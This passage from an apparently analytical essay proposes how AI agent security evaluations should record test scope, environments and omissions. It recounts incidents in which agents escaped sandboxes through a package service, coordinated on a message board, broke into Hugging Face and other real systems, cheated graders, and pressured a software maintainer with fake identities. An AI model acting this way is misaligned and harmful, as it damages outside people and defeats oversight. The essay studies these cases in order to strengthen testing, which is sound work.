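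All the benchmark's tasks involve web applications, and none of its groups covers password reset or flaws in the software that opens uploaded files. Caldwell and colleagues invite others to contribute tasks, so the list should grow, but the additions will depend on contributors' interests.

In *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim for a complete list from the start. All four authors work for China Mobile, and they published it in July as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts are works in progress and expire after six months, this one on 6 January 2027.

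They begin with an inventory of the agent: the model, the parts that take in outside material, the parts that plan and remember, and the tools and infrastructure underneath. They then define 55 metrics, each of which is the share of test cases the agent passes. Several would be useful for the expense agent, including tests of whether tools accept malicious commands and file paths, whether passwords and keys are stored in plain text, and whether an agent with read-only permission can change or delete anything.

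However, the inventory covers only the agent itself. The draft's diagram labels whatever the tools act on "real world", and no metric tests whether a website such as the expense portal checks who sent a request. Han and colleagues also exclude outside data that testers can't trace or reproduce, which might rule out many live websites. The component list includes the agent's software for parsing outside content, but only one metric, a general scan for known vulnerabilities, is likely to find a flaw there that a malformed PDF could exploit.

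The scoring can hide gaps too. Evaluators average the 55 results into a score out of 100 and can adjust the weights. With equal weights, an agent that failed every test for one of the 22 metrics in the largest group would lose only about 1.1 points. To limit this, Han and colleagues reserve the "low risk" label for agents without medium- or high-risk defects. They also treat an evaluation as incomplete if it doesn't cover the whole chain from input to action, including memory. They recommend, but don't require, disclosing the evaluation's boundaries with the score.

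ScopeBench has only 30 tasks but includes the hidden server function, while the draft has 55 metrics and none that covers it. A list's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it suits a particular product.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

Critics of such lists can object that nobody can list an attack that doesn't exist yet, and the data from Iyer and colleagues support this objection. In papers from early 2026, about 20% of the attacks mentioned were ones the paper itself introduced, up from 15% in the second half of 2024. The true share may be higher because the software tended to miss obscure attacks. At that rate, a list of attacks would be out of date within months.

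Components are easier to list. The expense portal has a login page whether or not anyone has found a new way to attack it, and its developers can find most of the other parts in the design documents and the code. Software can do some of the listing. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) used a coding agent to list the points where outsiders can reach a program and to write security tests that go through them. The tests for 215 of 226 known flaws passed an automatic check. Five experts then reviewed all the tests and widened those that were too narrow, so the agent's lists were useful but not sufficient.

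An inventory also answers part of the objection about unknown attacks. If nobody tested the login against any attack, the entry "login: absent" stays true even when attackers invent new methods. "Login: exercised" is a weaker statement because it covers only the attacks the testers used. A list of components is therefore better at showing what a test left out than at showing that the rest is safe.

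A developer still can't list components it doesn't know about, like METR's exposed endpoint. The level of detail is also arbitrary. Testers who tried only the password form can report full coverage if "login" is a single row, but only one row in five if the developer splits it into password entry, session expiry, password reset, delegated access and look-alike pages. An omission statement should therefore name the rows rather than give a percentage.

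A detailed list can still miss the weakness that matters inside a component. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a coding task in which the AI received 41 security requirements. None of them mentioned that certain text patterns can take a program extremely long to process, and the code failed the test because of this weakness. Tools can also behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, because an audit reveals only the behaviour that its inputs and environment trigger, as *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) notes.

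Combinations are harder to list because there are so many. Chu warns that harm can come from a series of actions that are each authorized. In the password-reset attack on the expense agent, for example, reading the mailbox and opening the reset page are each harmless alone. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the order of the steps can also matter.

Caldwell and colleagues had a similar problem in their much smaller test applications. A simple program that searched for the secret code could have caught 273 of the 558 violations. To catch the other 285 with fixed rules, they would have had to list every forbidden address, identity and operation for each task, so they had a language model read the runs instead.

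A developer could do something similar by testing the pairs that can redirect a payment and having a person or a model read complete runs to look for combinations nobody listed. The developer could then name the tested pairs in the omission statement and mark all other combinations as untested.

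## Whether the test environment itself must be documented

The lists in the previous section describe the product and the attacks on it, but not the test apparatus: whether an agent can reach the internet from the test machine, whether its tasks have solutions, and whether the grader gives credit for cheating. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents under test had acted against outside people or organizations. In each case the operators had been wrong about something they could have checked beforehand.

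### What the operators believed

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its products to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and could install software only through an internal package service. OpenAI believed this kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But the package service had its own internet connection and flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used the service to exchange messages and get online. In July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their tasks. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted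 about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

A pre-test record could have listed each service the agents could reach and what that service could reach in turn. This would have marked the package service as a possible way out, though it would not have revealed the flaws. Recording whether the tasks had known solutions would also have helped. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

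A line for earlier breaches of the same boundary might have been the most useful, because some people at OpenAI already knew of such a breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When the package service failed in early July, the people leading the response did not realize what the message board meant. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

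OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents involving six runs. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines, supplied by an outside partner called Irregular, did have internet access, but neither company knew. The agents got into the real systems of three organizations. Two had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

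The simplest line of documentation, "outbound internet access: none" with the name of whoever had checked it, mattered most here. Anthropic writes that careful validation of all internet access paths before the tests would have helped. A second line could have covered invented names, since the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. The operators also passed their mistake on to the agents in the prompt, which gave the agents a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Correcting the prompt might not have been enough, though, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and still continued.

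AISI's case was different because it had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. It was testing seven models on simulated company networks, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

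AISI correctly identified the boundary but misjudged what agents would do with the access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A pre-test record would therefore have needed the date of the decision and the models it covered. It could also have included whether anyone had solved the task by the permitted route using the final instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so fixing the prompt would have removed only part of the problem.

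### Whether a form would have helped

Testers who report only a setting may report what they wrongly believe it to be. If Anthropic had been asked only for the internet setting, it would have written "none", which is what it told the model. It is better to ask testers how they checked the setting. To answer, a tester would have had to start the machine, try to load an outside page and write down the result, which takes a few minutes and would very probably have shown that the connection was open.

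The same check would have misled OpenAI. An ordinary attempt to reach the internet from the sandbox would have failed, as one agent's did in July before it found another way. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, so its entry on a form would have been honest and backed by evidence, but still wrong. The form could at least have recorded how hard the testers had tried to get past the sandbox, since "blocked a direct connection" is a much weaker claim than "withstood a week of attacks by our best model". OpenAI now argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because systems change and small changes can combine to open a gap. It wants AI agents to attack such boundaries continuously.

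For AISI, the entry "internet access: open" would have been correct, but nobody would have learned anything new from it. The form would have helped only if it had required someone to reapprove the setting for each new model and that person had thought seriously about it.

A shared record might do more to keep information from getting lost between people. Anthropic attributes its false belief to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If both companies had signed the same description of the network, one of them would have had a chance to object. At OpenAI, the team that saw forbidden internet access in May could have added it to a record that the July responders had to read before restarting the tests. But the June response makes it doubtful that they would have read it and understood its importance.

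Live monitoring would probably have prevented more harm than any documentation form. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding work this way, but not these evaluations. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring not designed for the test. But it is easy to document that an evaluation has no monitoring, and the operators could have known this, unlike the flaws in the package service.

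*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Siddik treats the test environment as part of the security boundary and proposes that operators state the scope of a test, list the tools, credentials and outgoing connections, and test those connections before the run. Siddik also recommends that they keep network logs and transcripts, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must notify outsiders. Making the list before testing the connections is sensible because testers can use the list to decide what to check. Siddik acknowledges that two incident records can't establish how common such failures are.

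### When the grader rewards cheating

ExploitGym's grader also differed from what the agents and readers of the published description believed. The published version checks that the agent found the hidden answer and did so by exploiting the intended flaw. Some agents read about these two conditions online. Most had already got the answer by cheating but thought it would not be enough, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to find a way to satisfy the second condition. OpenAI's internal version did not check the second condition, so this extra work could not improve their scores.

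The missing check also affects what a score means. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. Suppose a model passes 300 of the 898 tasks but cheats on 100 of those 300. Its reported score is 33%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks as intended. The agents also shared discoveries on the message board, so their results no longer show what one agent can do alone.

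ExploitGym isn't unusual in this respect. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor passed popular agent benchmarks by cheating. Unless safeguards such as canary values and isolation have prevented cheating, a score shows only that the agent satisfied the grader, and readers need the logs or a stricter grader to learn whether it did the work. An operator who has changed a published grader should also say so beside the score.

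### Separating the agent from its surroundings

A grader that overlooks cheating makes an agent look more capable than it is. A weak boundary can make the agent look more dangerous than it is, and a strong one can hide how often it tries to get out. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a model that separates the agent's behaviour from the strength of the boundary. The model divides a run into attempts, such as tool calls or turns. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task as permitted, stop safely, escape its permitted scope, or carry on. An escape is any action that has an effect outside the permitted scope, even if the agent does not break out of a sandbox.

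The chance of an escape at a given attempt is

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets such a try succeed. Suppose two agents both escape on 1% of attempts. Agent A tries something forbidden on 20% of its attempts, but its environment blocks 95% of those tries (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). Agent B tries on only 2%, but its environment lets half of them through (0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01). In an environment that blocked nothing, A's escape rate would rise to 20% and B's to 2%. A tester who had recorded only the 1% would have treated the two as equally safe.

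The split also suggests that A's developer should work on the model's behaviour and B's tester should close the gaps in the environment. Bouke warns against treating *a* as a fixed trait of the agent, because what an agent tries depends on which tools it has and whether something has already blocked it. Agent A might try more often in the open environment, or less often if the permitted route worked better there.

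Few published tests allow this calculation. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment allowed the actions in about half of the runs where agents tried them. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3, so a report that gave only the successes would have shown a rate of 12% and left out 20 failed attempts.

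### Why stopping and running out of time matter

An agent with an impossible task can't finish it, so the run ends when the agent stops, escapes or runs out of attempts. If the chances stay the same at every attempt, Bouke's formula for the probability of an escape within K attempts is

F = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ],

where h is the total chance that the run ends at a given attempt. Take an agent with a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt and a limit of 200 attempts. If it never stops by itself, h is also 1%, and the probability of an escape is 87%. If it has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, h is 5% and the probability falls to 20%. More attempts would not raise it any further, because by then almost every run has ended. The agent is just as likely as before to escape at each attempt, but it makes far fewer of them.

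Some experimental evidence supports giving agents an exit. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9%. The published figures don't show whether the model just stopped instead of cheating or also became less inclined to cheat.

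The agent's way of quitting a task also has to work. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a cybersecurity task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, according to Anthropic's September follow-up, as quoted by Bouke. Anyone who saw only the final outcome would have concluded that the model had refused to stop. This was probably the fourth of Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger search raised the total to four, all in environments from the same partner.

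Testers also need to separate agents that fail from agents that run out of attempts. Suppose 100 agents get an impossible task and 20 attempts each. Ten escape, 30 hand the task back, and 60 are still trying when they reach the limit. If the tester reports "10 escapes, 90 failures", readers can't tell that 60 agents might have escaped with more attempts. This matters for products because customers may let an agent work much longer than the testers did.

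### What Bouke's audit found

Bouke examined 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the environment allowed an effect outside the permitted scope. The other two were experiments whose designers had kept all effects inside a sandbox. An open route to the internet played a part in 19 incidents, including one in which AISI had provided the route deliberately.

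Organizations have little reason to publish an incident in which the boundary held, and the reports rarely state how many earlier attempts it blocked, so the figure of 20 out of 22 does not show how weak test environments usually are. The figure of 19 is more useful because it suggests that outgoing connections should be among the first things a tester checks.

The incident reports often leave out information readers need to understand the agent's behaviour. Nine don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five don't mention whether it tried to stop. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that a task no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. This fits the idea that impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. But agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives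 them more time to find the message board, so the difference can't be attributed to impossibility alone.

Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded either out-of-scope effects or solutions that broke the task's rules. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a full, separate outcome, and 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of attempts from failure, including those that never mentioned the difference. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 90 didn't state whether the agent knew its limit. None reported every field needed for the model.

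These counts depend on the coding of one author, Bouke, who also invented the model that determined the questions. A second, blind reading of the incidents agreed with the first on safe stopping in 77% of cases, but on whether the task was possible in only 55%. For a sample of 30 evaluations, agreement on what counted as an attempt was 50%. Bouke then rechecked 50 of the evaluations, including all those that had released detailed logs, but the other 52 rest on a single reading. If every doubtful answer is resolved in one direction, the number of evaluations that did not distinguish running out of attempts from failure rises from 79 to 90. The exact figures are uncertain, but the finding that most evaluations leave out this distinction is fairly safe.

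### The proposed minimum lists

Bouke turns the gaps into two short lists. A report on an evaluation should include:

- what counts as an attempt, how many the agent had, and whether it knew the limit
- how often the agent stopped safely or asked a human for help, as an outcome separate from failure
- how often it ran out of attempts
- out-of-scope attempts, counted separately from those that had an effect
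- a log of each step, or at least the number of each kind of event at each attempt

A report on an incident should include:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it tried to use it
- what kind of weakness allowed the effect, such as an open connection or an exposed credential
- how many agents took part and how they shared information
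- when the event happened, when somebody detected it, and when the organization disclosed it

The number of agents belongs on the list because a small risk per agent adds up quickly when many run at once. If 20,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. The danger may be greater when agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did.

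These lists are for describing a run after it has happened. Neither requires operators to state beforehand which connections lead out of the environment and how they know. That requirement would have caught Anthropic's mistake. Siddik's steps cover these connections but not whether the agent can stop or whether its tasks have solutions. A useful record needs both kinds of information, and it can still be short.

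The example below does this for the expense agent. It is not an existing standard, and the entries are invented.

| Line | Entry before the test | How the tester checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ways out | The mailbox delivers only to test accounts | Sent an email to an outside address; it did not arrive |
| Credentials | One test account, no live keys | Searched the machine and its settings for keys |
| Invented names | No hotel or supplier on the receipts is real | Looked up every name and changed two |
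| Tasks | All 40 claims can be filed within the rules | A colleague filed each one, using the agent's instructions |
| Stopping | The agent can return a claim to the employee | Used the function once for each type of claim |
| Grader | Checks the amount, the recipient and all outgoing messages | Submitted five wrong claims; it rejected all five |
| Monitoring | An alert goes to the tester on duty, who can end the run | Triggered a false alarm |
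| Earlier problems | In January, an agent emailed a real hotel | Repeated the same task after the repair |
| Approval | For this model and this set of tools only | Lapses when either changes |

The third column is the most valuable, because a developer can fill in the second from memory. The checks also apply to ordinary products. A test agent that emails a real hotel about an invented invoice has bothered someone who never agreed to take part, even though it hasn't broken into anything. The table might take a day to complete.

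Layered disclosure would suit this record too. Customers mainly need the parts that affect the score, such as the grader, the tasks and the limit on attempts. The details of connections and credentials can stay with the operator, its partners and any auditor. If someone finds a mistake after publication, the operator should disclose it next to the result, as AISI did with the setup error in its December cyber range.

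### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, supported the work.

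These measures mostly concern AISI's actions rather than its records. The nearest to a recording duty is the incident report's commitment that somebody must actively justify internet access, which was previously standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route. A written justification and the results of those checks would cover the two lines that its July test most needed. Both would be more useful if they included the model's name, because the earlier judgment failed when it was still applied after the models it was meant for.

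Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, 2026. It is for organizations that test the cyber abilities of AI models or plan to use them in cyber defence, particularly when the agents can run code or use credentials and networks. The guidance defines a testing harness broadly, as the controls, tools, monitoring and infrastructure that people use to manage and observe an agent during a test. Its key actions ask operators to:

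- work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke
- test the emergency shutdown
- fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents

None of these actions requires publishing a record, but several would produce material worth keeping, including the analysis of possible misuse and the result of the shutdown test. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's case shows why, because its prompt described a boundary that did not exist.

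The companies have also changed their practices. OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company has also barred internet access while training its most advanced models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's outside partners must now meet requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

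None of this amounts to a common standard. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards, but AISI is not seeking to impose requirements. The Australian guidance covers only cyber testing and excludes the environments where agents do their real work. It would probably not cover a developer who tests the expense agent with malicious invoices, even though that agent also has tools, credentials and a mailbox.

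## Whether such reports get written and used

Even a common standard would change little if developers left most of it blank or nobody read the reports. Three audits have measured how much AI developers and testers report about their evaluations, using different methods on different documents. All three found large gaps, but none counted how often a report names the untested parts of a product.

### Three audits of reporting

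Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers. For each part of the audit card template, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account.

| What the report should explain | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
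| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid the auditors | 0.15 |

The reports covered limitations best. Eight gave comprehensive accounts, ten gave minimal ones and only two gave none. But these accounts covered very different things. The report on Cohere's Aya model discussed weaknesses in its prompts and its chain of evaluation tools, while an OpenAI system card mentioned only limits on what OpenAI could evaluate, such as classified information. No report stated what would make its findings out of date.

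The scores measure only disclosure, so a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. Staufer and colleagues also concede that such a coarse scale hides a lot of detail. The checklist behind their template includes the question "What aspects of the system were explicitly excluded from the evaluation scope?" This is closer to an omission statement than the template's main headings are, but answering it is optional. They scored only the broader heading, so the 1.25 doesn't show how many reports answered the question.

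Reuel and colleagues counted with software, which let them cover far more material. As of June 2026, they had covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked 50,461 entries, each combining a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. An ordinary entry needed to report the temperature (how random the model's output is) and the maximum output length. Entries for agents also needed to report the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one required item was missing from 96.5% of entries, and every agent entry lacked both the plan and the limits. Missing settings make conflicting scores hard to explain. For example, three organizations reported GPT-5 scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

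Information missing from this database may have been published elsewhere, since some results come from leaderboards, which often list little besides scores. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. This difference may be because outsiders disclose more, or because their results more often come from testing software that records settings automatically.

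The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, or 3 of 28 fields, but this figure needs even more careful interpretation. Software had written documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. The median therefore describes a benchmark without a card. Generating about 107 more cards would give most benchmarks one and could raise the median several times over, even if benchmark authors wrote no new documentation.

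Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on how well it reported each of five groups of details: the benchmark's version and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none reported what it cost to run the agents. AgentBench scored highest of the eight at 0.70, while WebArena scored 0.50 and OSWorld 0.30. The four papers on static benchmarks, which consist of fixed questions or programming exercises, averaged 0.66 on the four groups that apply to them.

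None of the eight fully identified its environment either. Testers often distribute an environment as a container image, a packaged copy of the software it needs. They can identify the image by a tag, such as "latest", or by a digest, a string calculated from the image's contents. The digest changes whenever the contents do, but the maintainer can move a tag to a different image at any time. If the developer of the expense agent reports testing on "portal:latest", someone who repeats the test later may get a different portal.

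One person scored the papers in a single pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so their scores are based on the abstracts and code repositories. Neither the SWE-bench paper nor the AgentBench paper names the software that ran the open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for model settings and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used for training, while SWE-bench got zero even though its paper reports training time. Giving MBPP zero too would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

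Removing the environment field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, so the field does not pull the average down as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The agent papers in this sample probably do disclose less, but the size of the difference can't be established from twelve papers and one scorer. The scores also don't depend on whether a paper reports missing components. WebArena would score 0.50 whether or not it mentioned the cookie that lets agents skip login.

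### Model cards as a precedent

Model cards have had longer to be adopted. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and they accounted for about 90% of downloads. Using software to search the cards, the researchers found a training section in 74.3% of them, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in only 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The share of all cards with a limitations section was falling over time.

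*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, but described their quality and structure as highly uneven. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while several other categories appeared in fewer than half. Developers seem most likely to report information they already have.

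The newest large count suggests little progress in reporting limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a tool that turns a model's page into a machine-readable inventory. Of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 16.7% had an entry for technical limitations and 9.8% had one for safety risks. The first figure is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the two counts used different samples and software, so we can't conclude that nothing has changed.

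The tool also missed information, since it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular cards and found that 12 had at least one section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, has sections on both intended use and limitations.

### Entries that say nothing

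Counting sections also overstates how much readers learn, because developers can fill a section with standard phrases without explaining where the model fails. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 11.6% of all limitations sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was about 89%.

Software can produce uninformative entries much faster than people can. In the inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated, the description field had text in 99.99% of cases, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than a placeholder. The tool probably inserted most of the placeholders, since tens of thousands of developers are unlikely to have written them independently. If so, the figure is poor evidence about developers, but it shows what can happen when a program must fill every field. Similarly, the script that Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote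 to check completed forms catches a missing temperature but accepts a meaningless value of 999.

Automatically generated text can be useful. Only 639 cards in the 2022 data had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools generated about 85% of those sections from a fixed template. Liang and colleagues still welcome the practice because it makes developers more aware of the emissions from training. A useful entry needs a value that changes from case to case. For example, "password reset: absent from test version 2" is a specific claim that somebody can check, whereas "testing may not cover all components" could apply to any product.

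### What happened in medicine

Medicine has much more experience with this kind of standard. Researchers and journal editors were worried about poor reports of randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment, so in 1996 they published CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. More than 600 journals have since endorsed it, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, a survey of journals' instructions to authors in 2014. Endorsement usually means a sentence in those instructions that supports, recommends or requires the checklist.

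Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The largest significant gain on a single item was for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's treatment group from the staff who enrol patients. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe this adequately, and about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers produced the random sequence and chose the number of patients. Trials in endorsing and other journals did not differ in how well they described the treatments.

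These are relative gains, so the absolute level of reporting can still be low. If 30% of trials in other journals described allocation concealment adequately, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that 54% did in endorsing journals, and nearly half would still not do so.

The pattern is mildly encouraging for omission statements. The significant gains on methods were for specific details that authors can easily forget, and a tester can forget to mention the login in the same way. Authors would describe the treatment even without a checklist, as developers will always describe the model. But the review wasn't designed to explain why some items improved more than others, so this is only one possible reading.

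Turner and colleagues could not show that endorsement caused the improvement, because none of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment. Endorsing journals may have had stricter editors or attracted more careful researchers, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Three of the review's five authors also led the CONSORT group. Turner and colleagues acknowledged these problems, and used wider margins of error than usual because many of the evaluations were weak. Their search ended in March 2010, so the review doesn't cover later versions of the checklist.

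They also couldn't find out whether editors checked that authors had followed the checklist. Journals counted as endorsers whether they merely recommended CONSORT or made authors submit a completed form, so strict enforcement might have a larger effect than these figures suggest. But endorsement alone has not fixed the reporting of trials, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes as inadequate almost thirty years after the first version.

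An AI standard would also be harder to enforce than a medical one, because AI developers publish their own system cards, while a medical journal can refuse a paper that leaves out required details. The laws described earlier require some disclosures, but not a list of what the tests omitted.

### Whether readers decide differently

The three audits examined only documents. Liang and colleagues came closer to studying readers with an experiment on Hugging Face. One of them, who worked for the company, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The team tracked the models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the cards were added, and compared them with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

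The 42 cards were posted in two batches. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the sample is too small to tell.

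Even the 29% rise in downloads isn't evidence that people used the stated limitations. The new cards were fuller in general, and users may have liked the clearer documentation. An effective safety warning should lead some people not to download a model that doesn't suit them, and a rise in total downloads can't show whether anyone made that choice. The result is more useful as a hint about incentives, since developers may be wrong to fear that a detailed card will drive users away.

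Other evidence concerns understanding or convenience. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes model and data cards, cites a 2022 study in which interactive cards helped users understand a model's behaviour. Reuel and colleagues showed their system to the 12 people they interviewed, and one described the time it saves as "huge". However, they had recruited the participants through their own networks and were asking about a tool they had built themselves.

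Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, partly because the reports help auditors reproduce tests. Other testers may therefore use an omission statement most, for example by testing the login when a report lists "login: absent". That would be a good use, but a different one from helping a purchasing manager choose a product.

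An experiment with buyers would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several hundred purchasing managers the same report on the expense agent, with a row about password reset in half the copies. They would record who approves the purchase, who asks the developer for another test, and who keeps reset emails out of the agent's mailbox. A third version could replace the row with a general disclaimer. If managers responded no more to the specific row than to the disclaimer, the case for writing omission statements for buyers would be much weaker.

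### What might raise completion

Software can record many details without anyone having to remember them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that every zero in their audit came from missing information rather than false statements. They conclude that testing software should save the details automatically, and that stricter peer review would help less. To show how, they wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source agents to save a record at the end of each run. This works well for the model's name, the step limit and the image digest, because the software already has them.

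A missing login is harder to record because it leaves nothing in the log, but software could compare the log with a list of the real product's functions. Suppose the real expense portal has 60 server functions, the copy has 25 of them, and the agent called 18 of those during the test. The software could list 35 functions as absent and 7 as present but never used. The tester would only have to explain the reasons for these gaps and their effect on the safety claim. However, the vendor would have to share the list of functions, and a record that the agent called a function doesn't show that the test included an attack on it.

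Developers seem to need some pressure to fill in voluntary fields. The system built by Reuel and colleagues lets them state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and in June that field was empty throughout the database. The system was new, so this is weak evidence. Its designers avoid pass marks and rankings, and prefer to show readers what is missing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard could go slightly further by accepting a record with each result and displaying its fields beside the score. A leaderboard's maintainer could do this without industry-wide agreement.

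Requests from official bodies may not be enough to get this information reported. Of 21 governance documents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only two included requests for details of the auditors' access and resources, so the reports' low score of 0.35 on that point is unsurprising. But eight included requests for information about the integrity of the process, such as how developers choose and pay auditors, and the reports scored even lower on that. Many of these documents were voluntary or didn't apply to the 20 reports, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a binding rule would achieve.

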